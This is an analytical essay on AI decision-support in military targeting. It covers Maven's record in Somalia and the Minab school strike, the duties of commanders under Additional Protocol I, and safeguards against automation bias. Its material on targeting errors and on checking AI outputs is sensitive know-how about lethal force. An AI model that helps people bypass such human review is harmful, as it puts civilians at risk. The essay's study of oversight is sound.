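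### Strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia

Single cases can show how a mistake happened but not how common it is. In Somalia, it is possible to make a rough comparison between the periods before and after Maven was introduced, because the date is known. According to Manson, the military introduced it in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase that housed US special forces. By then, the United States had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, and others in the country for over a decade.

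Developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the system's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars. His remark suggests that the military felt free to experiment there, although he was not describing any particular strike.

Shabibi compares Airwars' counts for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after.

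| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4 and the number of civilian deaths by a factor of 3.2, so each strike killed about a third more civilians on average. The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the additional deaths. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

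Nineteen deaths is a small number on which to base a conclusion. Even if each death were independent, the usual formula would give a 95% confidence interval for the change in the rate from a fall of about 16% to a doubling. The true uncertainty is larger because one bomb can kill a whole family, and one or two especially bad strikes could produce the entire difference.

The counts also have weaknesses. "Alleged" strikes include some that the United States has not confirmed, and "at least" means the true number of deaths may be higher in either period. If local journalists or monitoring groups covered the later strikes more thoroughly, they would have recorded more of the deaths, and the recorded rate would have risen even if the actual rate had not changed.

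A larger problem is that the US government loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven arrived. Suppose commanders used to call off an attack whenever they saw a family near the target, and the new rules let them go ahead if the target was important enough. They would carry out more strikes, and the additional strikes would be riskier. The number of strikes and the deaths per strike would both rise, as they did, even without new software.

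Separating the two causes would require comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets. Shabibi notes that the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified. Without this information for Somalia, the later period is only the period when Maven was available, and Maven may have had no part in many of the 153 strikes.

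The Intercept published the same investigation as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Deaths did rise after the military implemented AI, but many readers will take the headline to mean that AI caused the deaths, which the figures cannot show. Shabibi says more carefully that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they could also hide a real improvement. If Maven made each strike safer while the new rules made strikes more dangerous, the total could be the same.

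### Whether AI has made attacks more precise

Supporters of AI targeting say it makes attacks more precise and so spares civilians. Albergotti compares it to self-driving cars, which sometimes cause terrible accidents but drive more cautiously than people and have far fewer fatal ones. Regulators can count a car's crashes and the miles it has driven. Testing the claim about AI targeting would require similar figures, but the public has no reliable count of the mistakes in AI-assisted strikes and does not know how many strikes the software played a part in.

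"Precise" can also describe either how accurately a weapon hits its aim point or how accurately the target was identified. At Minab, the weapons were precise in the first sense, since the missiles seem to have hit the building that the planners had chosen. The mistake was about what the building was. A more accurate missile would still have hit the school, and a computer-vision model that correctly recognised every truck and radar on the base would not have helped either.

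In the best-known measurement of Maven's accuracy, the software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, as cited by Air Force Times.

The data are more than two years old, and computer vision has improved a great deal since then, so they are a poor guide to the version that US forces used in Iran. The comparison was also incomplete, because Air Force Times gives no figure for human analysts in bad weather, when they too must do worse. The percentages also leave out false alarms, such as tractors marked as tanks, and a commander worried about civilians would most need to know how often those happen.

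Some of the difficulty comes from enemy camouflage rather than the software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He was describing drones at the front, where both sides have had years to learn how to hide. His figure may not carry over to other wars, and automatic targeting might do better in Somalia or Syria.

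A system that performs worse than people can still help them. At the 2024 rates, analysts would miss 16 of every 100 objects. If Maven's misses were independent of theirs, it would find 60% of those 16, and together they would identify about 94 of the 100. If Maven missed everything the analysts missed, perhaps because the same smoke or netting hid it from both, they would still identify only 84. Barisha shows that Maven sometimes found what people had overlooked, so the combined figure was probably above 84.

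Finding more objects does not by itself reduce civilian deaths. Some of the extra objects will be civilian vehicles, like the one at Barisha, and some will be enemy vehicles that the force would otherwise have left alone. To protect civilians, the software would have to help people recognise them, by finding a school near a base or a family in a car. The 2024 figures do not measure whether it does.

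Fewer errors per strike may also not reduce total harm if the number of strikes grows. If software halves the share of attacks that hit the wrong target while a force carries out four times as many attacks, the number of wrong targets hit doubles. In Somalia, keeping civilian deaths at 25 during the later period would have required the rate to fall from 0.39 to 0.16 deaths per strike, a cut of nearly 60%. An official's claim that AI has made attacks more precise could therefore be true even if a monitor correctly reports that more civilians are dying.

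Testing the claim properly would require a list of strikes showing whether software had proposed or detected each target and what investigators later found there. The military knows how software was used, but what the list says about the results would depend on whether the military investigates and accepts the findings. Cooper told Congress in May that his staff had looked into 39 reported incidents in Iran and found that only one, at Minab, corresponded to a US strike. That attack killed at least 157 people, but as long as the official record includes no deaths there, an average based on it would count the attack as harming nobody.

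## What the law requires a commander to judge

Whether an attack is lawful under international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, depends in large part on what the people who planned and approved it knew, what they could have found out, and how they responded. The law permits some attacks that commanders expect to kill civilians and forbids some that turn out to harm nobody, so even an accurate count of the dead does not settle whether an attack was lawful.

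Most of the written rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. It places the main duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes staff officers as well as the commander. They have to:

- attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects (Articles 48, 51 and 52);
- treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt (Article 50), and presume in case of doubt that a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, is not in military use (Article 52);
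- take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations (Article 57);
- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective (Article 57);
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, so as to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it (Article 57);
- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", which is the rule of proportionality (Articles 51 and 57);
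- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive (Article 57).

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. An enemy who hides drones in a town may be breaking the law, but under Article 51 that does not release the attacker from any of these duties.

The presumption of civilian status protects people only if someone doubts whether a target is military. Article 52 gives schools as an example, but the people who prepared the Minab target reportedly did not know that the building was a school. A display that hides the age of an image can therefore weaken the presumption without anyone deciding to ignore it, because users may not see a reason to doubt what the image shows.

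### Which states the rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the Protocol, according to the encyclopaedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The treaty therefore does not bind the United States or Israel, whose use of AI in targeting is the best documented.

Customary law still binds states outside the Protocol. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. The ICRC describes the rules on attacks as existing in both the Protocol and custom, where they also cover wars between a state and an armed group. The Swedish organisation Diakonia considers the central duties of precaution clearly established as custom. Wolf calls the duty to verify only "likely" to be part of it. A state outside the Protocol can accept such a duty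 in general but dispute a detail of the treaty's wording, such as how doubt should count.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers assess a commander's decision by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position. A reasonable commander has ordinary military training and experience, acts in good faith, and makes sensible use of the information reasonably available at the time.

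Suppose a strike on a warehouse kills nine people who were sheltering in its cellar. If nobody on the attacking side could have known about them, their deaths do not make the attack unlawful. But if a patrol had reported them to headquarters an hour earlier, the commander would have to explain why the report did not change the decision. The standard also allows two reasonable commanders to weigh the same facts differently.

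Several states joined the Protocol with declarations, reproduced in WIPO's legal database, about which information counts in judging a commander's decision. Austria treats the information "actually available" to the commander as decisive. Australia refers to commanders' assessment of information from all sources available to them at the time. Belgium counts only relevant information that was available to the commander and that it was "feasible for him to obtain".

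These phrases could lead to different results when a system holds more than it shows. In the earlier example, the baker's van was among 390 detections that never reached the screen. A commander could argue that information nobody had seen was not "actually available". But the record was in the headquarters' database, and opening it might have taken a minute. The more a system stores, and the easier it is to search, the more a commander could reasonably have found out. It would still be unreasonable to expect anyone to read 400 entries before every attack.

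A commander can't avoid the problem by choosing to know little. According to a report to the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, quoted by Wolf, a commander has a duty to set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and to direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly.

### One attack, duty by duty

Suppose the file on the warehouse now includes a score of 0.91 for being a drone store, an estimate of three civilian deaths, and a recommendation to use a 500-pound bomb. The commander has 40 minutes to decide, and a surveillance drone could reach the street in 15.

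| Entry in the file | Facts the system can help establish | What someone still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.91 | What the sources show, their dates, and how often such scores have been right in towns | Whether the remaining doubt is small enough to attack |
| Three civilian deaths | Who is usually nearby at this hour, and how far the blast would reach | Whether the harm would be excessive |
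| 500-pound bomb | The likely effects of other weapons and other times of attack | How much military risk to accept in order to spare civilians |

The score concerns what is in the building, which is only part of the legal test. Under Article 52, a warehouse is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. If the enemy moved the drones out on Monday and has no plans to return, destroying the empty building on Tuesday probably offers no such advantage, even though the label "drone store" could still fairly describe what the building was for.

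A system's label can differ more from the legal test when the target is a person. The ICRC explains that in a war against an armed group, forces may target fighters, but may target civilians only while they participate directly in hostilities. A score for affiliation with the group doesn't establish that a person is a fighter or is participating directly in hostilities, since the group may also employ clerks and teachers.

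The commander then has to decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable. Even if testing has shown that a score of 0.91 is right for 91 in 100 buildings in towns like this one, the other nine are something else. The Protocol sets no percentage at which doubt ends. Wolf asks what probability is enough but does not propose a figure. A reasonable commander might well accept more doubt about an isolated shed than about a building on a busy street.

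The surveillance drone may remove some of the doubt. It can arrive with 25 minutes to spare, so sending it looks feasible unless it is urgently needed elsewhere. States generally understand "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. On Wolf's reading, a check is feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage.

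That makes the error rate legally important. Wolf imagines a measure that halves the number of wrongly proposed targets. If 20 in 100 are wrong, it prevents ten mistakes in every 100 targets, but if only one in 100 is wrong, it prevents one mistake in every 200. If the measure delays each attack by an hour, the force accepts ten hours of delay per mistake prevented in the first case and 200 hours in the second. A force could reasonably refuse the measure in the second case and be obliged to take it in the first, but it can't tell which case it is in unless it has estimated its error rate.

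If the building is a drone store, the next duty concerns how and when to attack it. Suppose a smaller bomb would be expected to kill one civilian instead of three, but has an 80% chance of destroying the drones instead of 95%. Waiting until 3 a.m. would probably harm nobody, but there is a 30% chance that the enemy will launch the drones before then. Software can supply all these figures, but the commander must decide whether the expected saving of two lives justifies a 15-point drop in the chance of success.

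Under Article 57, if several military objectives offer a similar advantage, forces must attack the one where they expect the least danger to civilians. For example, attacking a launch site in an empty field might offer a similar advantage to attacking the warehouse. Decision-support systems could make this duty much easier, because they can compare hundreds of targets at once. But a list ranked only by military importance would not show the commander which attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

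The estimate of three deaths raises the question of proportionality only after that. It could mean that three night watchmen will almost certainly die. It could also be an average of a 90% chance that nobody dies and a 10% chance that 30 people do, because the hall next door is sometimes full. A commander who knew about the hall would probably check whether there was an event that night.

The estimate also leaves out harm that the law counts, including injuries and damage to civilian objects. The farm track that carries the hospital's fuel runs past this warehouse, so a strike could leave the hospital without power. Lawyers disagree more about such indirect harm than about deaths from the blast, but a commander who could foresee it would have good reason to consider it.

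Military advantage, the other side of the comparison, is just as open to interpretation. Australia and Belgium measure it by the attack as a whole, and Australia includes the security of the attacking forces. Suppose the warehouse is one of 12 drone stores that the force plans to hit tonight, and that hitting all 12 would stop the nightly raids. If each strike is expected to kill three civilians, the fair comparison is between stopping the raids and all 36 deaths. Counting only the three deaths from this strike would be misleading.

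Even if a commander knew exactly how many drones an attack would destroy and how many civilians it would kill, there is no common unit for comparing the two. The commander would still have to judge whether the civilian deaths would be "excessive".

The commander must also give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. In this case, a warning might let the enemy move the drones. The commander must also stop the attack if new facts make it apparent that it would be unlawful. If a van pulls up and four people start unloading flour, a system monitoring the street could raise an alarm faster than a person could, but someone would still have to decide whether the flour makes the attack unlawful. Without a camera on the street, such facts cannot become apparent, which is one reason why the wider duty of constant care matters.

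### Whether numbers displace judgement

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey (2026), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, argues that relying too heavily on computational models can displace the judgement that proportionality requires. Dorsey traces the habit to the Vietnam War, when the US military scored villages on measures such as enemy presence and government control. The scores looked objective because they were numbers, but they depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports.

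A later example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which US officers needed a superior's approval. It was not meant to define how much harm was lawful. Dorsey is concerned that it became an anchor, meaning that later judgements shifted towards it. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018, but the limits Israel reportedly used in Gaza show that the approach survived elsewhere. Those limits could work as permission to cause harm up to the number set.

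Dorsey also objects that people consider proportionality before precautions. Precautions come first, and proportionality concerns the harm that remains after a force has taken them. A screen that presents one plan with three expected deaths prompts the commander to ask whether three is too many before asking whether anyone needs to die. In the example, waiting until 3 a.m. might have avoided all three deaths.

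This second point follows closely from the text of Article 57 and seems hard to rebut. The claim about anchoring is plausible but less well supported, because Dorsey relies on history and legal analysis rather than on experiments comparing commanders who see a number with those who don't. Using numbers can also restrain attacks. With a cut-off of zero, every strike expected to kill a civilian goes to a senior officer, and investigators can compare a recorded estimate of three deaths with the result. Dorsey objects to letting a number replace the evaluation, but still wants forces to measure civilian harm in the same way before and after attacks.

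Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply a similar concern to precautions. Drawing on the reported Israeli use of AI, they argue that these systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. They therefore reject the assumption that the systems are harmless because they merely assist people. Their case study relies on facts that the Israeli military disputes, but the legal point does not depend on those facts, because the duty to verify applies to people who plan an attack as well as to those who approve it. If staff treat the software's list as already verified, they have failed in that duty before the commander sees the list.

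Wolf also concludes, from the purpose of the rule, that the duty to verify must cover every stage at which a civilian could become a target by mistake, including the choice of software and of the features it looks for. Otherwise, a mistake at one stage could undo careful work at the previous one. During the Kosovo war in 1999, an air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had been mistaken for a different building.

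Woodcock makes the most far-reaching argument, which concerns human agency, or people's part in applying the law. Woodcock distinguishes systems that supply information from systems that would advise whether an attack is proportionate, and considers the second type unfit for that purpose. Proportionality depends on the circumstances of the particular attack, whereas a learned model compares that attack with patterns in past data. Judging proportionality also requires weighing things that have no common measure, and it requires placing a value on human life, which in Woodcock's view a machine cannot do.

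A practical problem also strengthens the case against automated recommendations on proportionality. To train such a model, developers would need past attacks correctly labelled "excessive" or "not excessive". A person can check whether an image shows a lorry, but these labels would only record what earlier officials had thought. A model trained on the files of a permissive campaign would therefore reproduce that campaign's permissive judgements.

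Woodcock worries that unreliable, biased or opaque outputs from systems that only supply information can shape legal reasoning without anyone noticing. The risk is real, but it also applies to human intelligence reports, so it supports checking the information more than rejecting the software.

### Whether the law prescribes a way of thinking

Other lawyers would start from results. On their view, the law exists to limit harm and requires reasonable care, but does not tell a commander how to think. If a force with decision-support software hits fewer civilians than one without it, they would say it doesn't matter whether its officers deliberated in the right way.

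Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not require a minimum time for reflection or an understanding of how a tool works. According to Blanchard and Bruun, states broadly accept that people may rely on automated technology to support the evaluations the law requires, but only within limits, because people must keep their agency in targeting decisions. The exact limits remain disputed.

Arguments about human judgement can also idealise humans. In a post for the Lieber Institute, Anna Greipl observes that lawyers tend to imagine a rational decision-maker, free of emotion and bias and in control of the technology. Real commanders do not fit this ideal, and Greipl points out that companies can use it to sell software as the more objective decision-maker. Greipl proposes studying how people and systems influence each other, including through outputs that do not state anyone's legal status.

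If the test is reasonable care, the law can require commanders to use AI as well as to limit its use. Wolf treats the choice between a human method and an AI-assisted one as itself a precaution, and sees no inherent reason for the AI-assisted method to make more mistakes. Suppose staff working by hand wrongly identify eight targets in every 100, and the same staff using software wrongly identify four in the same time. A commander who has the software and refuses to use it would struggle to show that the force had done everything feasible. If the software instead doubled the mistakes but worked five times as fast, the force would have to show that the extra speed justified putting more civilians at risk.

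This duty has limits. Algeria's declaration refers to the "means available at the time", and a state does not break the law merely because it lacks a system that a richer one owns. Identifying targets more accurately also does not settle whether an attack would cause excessive harm.

The two views differ most over a commander who approves the warehouse strike without thinking, when a careful commander would also have approved it. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks that may be expected to cause excessive harm, and this one could not have been expected to. But the duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon requires action. If nobody considered the smaller bomb or the later hour, the force has probably breached that duty, however the attack turned out. The law may not prescribe a mental process, but applying it involves some questions that nobody can answer without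 thinking.

### Relying on an output that nobody could check

Commanders often have to act on information they cannot check in time. Suppose a system reports a missile launcher in open desert, about to fire at a city. Tests in similar terrain show that the system is rarely wrong about launchers, nothing contradicts the report, and three minutes remain before the launch. A reasonable commander could rely on the system without knowing how its model works, just as officers rely on radar.

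Relying on the score for the warehouse would be harder to justify if the drone was available but nobody sent it. It would also be unreasonable to ignore a contrary report, to use the system in a town after testing it only in open country, or to rely on a score whose error rate nobody had estimated. In each case the commander had a way to reduce the risk or a specific reason not to trust the output. The model's opacity makes checks outside the model more important and does not excuse these failures.

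Lack of time is a harder excuse to assess. An officer with 30 nominations to review in an hour may have no time to find a second source. Military need can count in deciding what is feasible, so a fast pace is not unlawful in itself. But the people who set that pace are planning attacks, and they have to justify omitting the checks it leaves no time for. They may be able to do so if the enemy is about to overrun a position, but a daily quota is a much weaker reason.

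Wolf argues that if a system has an extremely high rate of false positives and human reviewers do not correct them, using the system may itself amount to an indiscriminate attack. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, States must also review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are legal. Blanchard and Bruun report that it is unclear how far this duty covers decision-support systems, although the ICRC argues that it should cover those that are built into weapons or influence their use.

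### Who is responsible for a mistaken attack

Breaking one of these rules is not always a crime. Article 85 of the Protocol makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the statute of the International Criminal Court uses "intentionally". A commander who honestly believed that a bakery was a drone store did not intend to attack civilians, even if the belief was careless. Many lawyers read "wilfully" to include recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk), but they dispute whether recklessness is enough at the International Criminal Court.

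Mistaken attacks that result from relying on software can fall between honest error and intent. Suppose a commander approves 50 of the software's target nominations without checking them, knowing from tests that about one in ten is wrong. The commander expects about five mistaken attacks but believes that each individual target is probably genuine. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that the commander intended to attack civilians in any one of the five. The case for recklessness would be stronger, particularly if a quick check was available.

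Superiors can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent crimes by their subordinates, but only if a subordinate committed one. Software cannot commit a crime, so the rule does not apply to a commander whose only failure was to supervise a system badly.

Proof is another obstacle. Blanchard and Bruun describe two problems from the debate on autonomous weapons that can also arise with decision-support systems. It may be impossible to explain why a system produced a particular output, and the output may reflect choices by many people, from developers to users. A court would need to know what the commander saw and which doubts had been removed before the commander received the file. People and states remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

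Under Article 91, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of the members of its armed forces, even if no individual is found guilty, and may have to pay compensation for violations. Not every mistake makes the state liable under this rule, because an attack that goes wrong after everyone has taken all feasible precautions may involve no violation.

Several small failures can add up to a larger one. If an analyst in one office records that a building has become a school, but planners in another office never see the note, as reportedly happened at Minab, each planner may have a defence of honest mistake. The state would find that defence much harder to use, because its forces had the information and decided where to keep it.

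## Measures that could preserve judgement

The analyst who noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 recorded them, but the note never reached the people who chose the target. Some proposed safeguards would fix such communication gaps. Others would slow the pace of targeting, or change reviewers' habits or the orders they work under. Researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards, mostly on civilians doing low-stakes tasks.

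| Measure | Constraint it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the source and age of data | Outputs that are hard to check | Inferred from cases such as Minab |
| Second check from independent evidence | Reviewers repeating the system's errors | Calculation |
| Recording one's own assessment first | Automation bias | Experiments, mainly with civilians |
| Explanations | Opaque outputs | Experiments, with mixed results |
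| Training | Automation bias and algorithm aversion | Indirect comparisons |
| Matching nominations to review capacity | Pace | Calculation |
| Protected authority to pause | Procedures that reward approval | Recommended only |
| Logs and review after strikes | Errors that nobody discovers | Recommended, and partly in use |

### Showing the source and age of data

Each statement in a target file could list its source and the date of the underlying observation. Once the observation passed a set age, the software would suspend the target's approval until an analyst found newer evidence. This would prevent a busy officer from approving the target after overlooking a small date on the screen.

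A targeting display has to show the date of the evidence behind a target's classification, because the date of the last review can mislead. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so a "last reviewed" date might have made an old classification look current.

Checking 6,000 planned targets every 90 days would mean about 67 checks a day. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 22 hours a day, which is work for roughly three analysts. This would cost little compared with an air campaign, although 20 minutes may be too short to check a building in a crowded town.

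If intelligence agencies refuse to reveal their sources, they could give each informant a code, so that an officer can see when two reports came from the same person without learning who it is.

### A second check, and what changed after Minab

A reviewer making a second check has to look for evidence that was not used in the nomination. The check helps far more when its errors are independent of the system's, as in the earlier example of a million adults, although it also rejects some real fighters.

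US Central Command has reportedly added checks of this kind. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), a news summary drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes that the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made to Maven after the school strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The command has added more open-source intelligence and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

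If Maven now runs these comparisons on every target, they address the main weakness at Minab, where nobody had a reason to request a comparison. But Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If staff remove a school from a target list but nobody corrects the original entry, the school could appear on a later list. The summary gives no figures for how many errors the new checks have found or missed, and some defence officials remain worried about outdated intelligence.

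False alarms are likely to be the main drawback. Suppose 50 of 10,000 target entries are wrong, and the software flags 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the correct ones. It produces about 540 warnings, of which only 45 identify wrong entries. At ten minutes each, the warnings take 90 hours to investigate, and more than nine in ten are false. Analysts may start dismissing them quickly. The software also misses five wrong entries, and staff who expect it to catch such errors may assume that any entry without a warning is correct.

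### Whether an AI check is independent of the AI it checks

An AI system's ability to independently check another depends more on the evidence each uses than on who built them. If one model classifies a building as a barracks from a 2012 database entry, a second model that compares recent images and detects a playground adds new evidence, even if the same company supplied both. But if a language model reviews the target nomination using only the file that produced it, it may agree with the first model because both relied on the same old entry.

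Data from different sources may also be less independent than they look. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports a proposal to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to human reviewers. This check might well have found the school. However, a public map can copy an old directory, and many clinics in a war zone are not on any map. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school. A public listing is therefore a good reason to look again, but the lack of one is poor evidence that no civilians are there.

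A force could measure how often two systems miss the same errors by planting known mistakes in test files. Suppose each system misses 20 of 100 planted errors. If their misses were independent, about four errors would get past both. If they both miss 15 of the same ones, the second system catches only five of the 20 that got past the first. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, such as listing a school inside a former base as a military site, or the test would overstate how well the second system checks the first.

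People still have to resolve conflicts between the military database and other records. An enemy could easily exploit a rule that automatically dropped every target with a conflicting record, and always trusting the military database would repeat the mistake made at Minab.

### Recording one's own assessment first

The software could hide its label until an analyst has looked at the image and written down a judgement, such as "warehouse, probably civilian, low confidence". It would then reveal the label and send serious disagreements to another reviewer. The written judgements would also record what analysts would have decided without the software, which is otherwise very hard to reconstruct.

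Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea outside the military in *To Trust or to Think*. Their participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

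Choosing ingredients is very different from approving an air strike, and people who record a judgement first can still be swayed by bad advice. Holbrook's participants identified the target before receiving the robot's advice, and many still reversed their answers when it disagreed, although its disagreement was random. The West Point cadets also answered before seeing the advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the study did not measure the effect of the order.

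A written judgement can also make people defend it when it is wrong, which would increase algorithm aversion. Analysts cannot form their own view of an output that combines thousands of phone records, or assess 400 overnight detections by hand. Hiding the machine's label on a random one in ten nominations would take less work and still show whether staff judge differently when they see it first.

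### Explanations that lead to evidence

Explanations are meant to let reviewers check an AI output that would otherwise be only a score. *Exploring Automation Bias in Human–AI Collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and found that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust when they are too technical, too demanding or too simple. The risk was greatest for less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. In a targeting cell, those may be the junior analysts who see the output first.

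An explanation helps if it makes reviewers better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose reviewers approve 80 of 100 correct nominations and 40 of 100 wrong ones. After the software adds explanations, they approve 95 of the correct ones and 60 of the wrong ones. A developer could truthfully report that reviewers accept more correct nominations, even though they also accept 50% more wrong ones. A trial that counted only total approvals, or asked users how much they trusted the system, would not show the increase in wrong approvals.

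The most useful explanation for nominating the warehouse as a target would probably be a short list of evidence for and against, with each item available for the officer to open. "Lorry seen three times, Monday to Wednesday" would link to three video clips, and "bakery van seen every morning" would give the officer a reason to hesitate. Reviewing the evidence takes time, and the software can list only the counter-evidence it has collected and recognised.

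Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend preserving models' written reasoning so that others can audit it. The record is worth keeping, although it is not a reliable account of how a model reached its answer.

### Training

Training can teach staff when a system tends to fail and let them practise disagreeing with it. The Patriot crews' training did the opposite. The West Point study could not show whether education made the cadets more resistant to bad advice.

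Having analysts practise on the system they will use, with immediate feedback, seems more promising than a short general introduction to AI, which could leave them overconfident. Trainers could give analysts 100 old files, in which 90 target nominations are known to be right and ten wrong, and then show each analyst which errors they missed and which good nominations they rejected. Some of the errors would have to be omissions, such as a clinic that the software did not display.

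Trainers need to choose carefully how many wrong target nominations to include in training. If half the nominations are wrong in training but only one in 50 is wrong in real use, analysts may learn to reject good advice. If the training rate matches real use, they may see too few errors to learn from. Trainers could start with many errors to teach analysts what failures look like, then move to a realistic mix.

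Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), which compares bills before the US Congress, reports that the Senate's annual defence bill would require training in how to question, override or disengage AI outputs. However, most of the proposals do not describe what effective training would involve or how it should address automation bias. A separate bill from Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects its staff's performance and skills over time. This matters because analysts who have relied on software to identify buildings for two years may no longer be able to check its results.

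### Matching nominations to review capacity

A headquarters can decide how long a proper review takes and then accept only as many target nominations as its staff can handle. Twelve reviewers working eight hours each have 5,760 minutes in total. Keeping a quarter of that free for sudden increases and hard cases leaves 4,320 minutes, enough for 144 nominations at half an hour each. If the software proposes 400, the headquarters can bring in more reviewers or leave 256 for later. Reviewing all 400 in the same 4,320 minutes would allow less than 11 minutes for each.

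In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch asks states to keep the speed and scale of AI decision-support systems "within the cognitive capacities of users". No published trial shows where that limit lies for targeting staff. A military force would have to find it by varying how long reviewers have and counting how many planted errors they catch.

A limit means that some real targets go unattacked, and the software's ranking may determine which ones. The limit could also become a quota, which Schmitt feared might happen with the daily cap on endangered civilians in Gaza. To avoid this, commanders could treat unused capacity as time for harder cases rather than as missed output. Defence against an incoming missile would need a separate procedure, because the missile's flight time sets the deadline.

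As Just Security points out, none of the Senate bills it examined addresses the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations. The bills require human judgement but do not specify how much time it needs, so a commander could meet a requirement for human approval while spending only a few seconds on each target.

### Protected authority to pause

Any analyst, lawyer or officer in the targeting cell could be allowed to place a short hold on a target nomination by giving a one-line reason. To override the hold, a named superior would have to write down why. The hold would stay out of the performance record of the person who placed it, and no replacement target would be due that day. This would reverse the arrangement in which refusing a target takes more work than approving it.

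Approvals could also expire automatically. If a planned strike has not happened within a set period, such as two hours, someone would have to confirm the facts again before launch. Where hours pass between assessment and attack, as they often did in Gaza, this would stop outdated strikes from going ahead when nobody rechecks them.

The evidence for giving officers a right to pause an attack comes from cases in which someone's doubt had no effect. On the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, one officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but the crew did not change its label. A right to pause might not have saved the airliner, because the crew had only a few minutes to decide. No experiment has tested whether officers would use such a right in a targeting cell, where calling a halt could still anger a superior.

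The Senate defence bill would require that commanders and operators can supervise, intervene in or terminate a system's use of force. This is important for a weapon that selects its own targets but less useful for decision support, because switching off the software does not cancel a strike that people have already approved. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose naming one person in the chain of command as accountable for each attack in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. That person would have a strong reason to ask questions, but could also be blamed for a database that others neglected.

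### Logs and review after strikes

A useful log would store what the commander saw as well as the decision. It would include the software version, the options on the screen, the dates of the images, the sources that reviewers opened and any doubts that someone deleted. Investigators at Minab would then know whether the approving officer could see how old the information was. Such records are sensitive, since an enemy who obtained them would learn how the force finds its targets.

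Logs alone cannot show whether a target was what the file described. To find out, a force has to investigate strikes afterwards, including some that nobody has complained about. If it examines a random 300 out of 13,000 strikes and finds no wrong targets, the true error rate is probably below about 1%, because at that rate the chance of finding none in 300 would be about 5%. An error rate of 1% would still mean 130 wrong targets. The calculation assumes that investigators can establish whether the target was correct in every sampled case, which is often impossible from the air.

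The US military already has a procedure for part of this work. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the military completed the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, which covered basic questions such as whether the missiles had hit and damaged the intended target. According to three sources, leaders then held off for months on ordering the third stage, a standard review of the intelligence. A review that depends on leaders to order it can stall when its findings would be most embarrassing. A fixed deadline, or an outside body with the power to start the review, would help.

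There are also fewer staff for such reviews. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme launched in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks in depth before attacks. The Trump administration ended it in practice in 2025, although the policies remain on paper. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm, but nobody can now test this directly.

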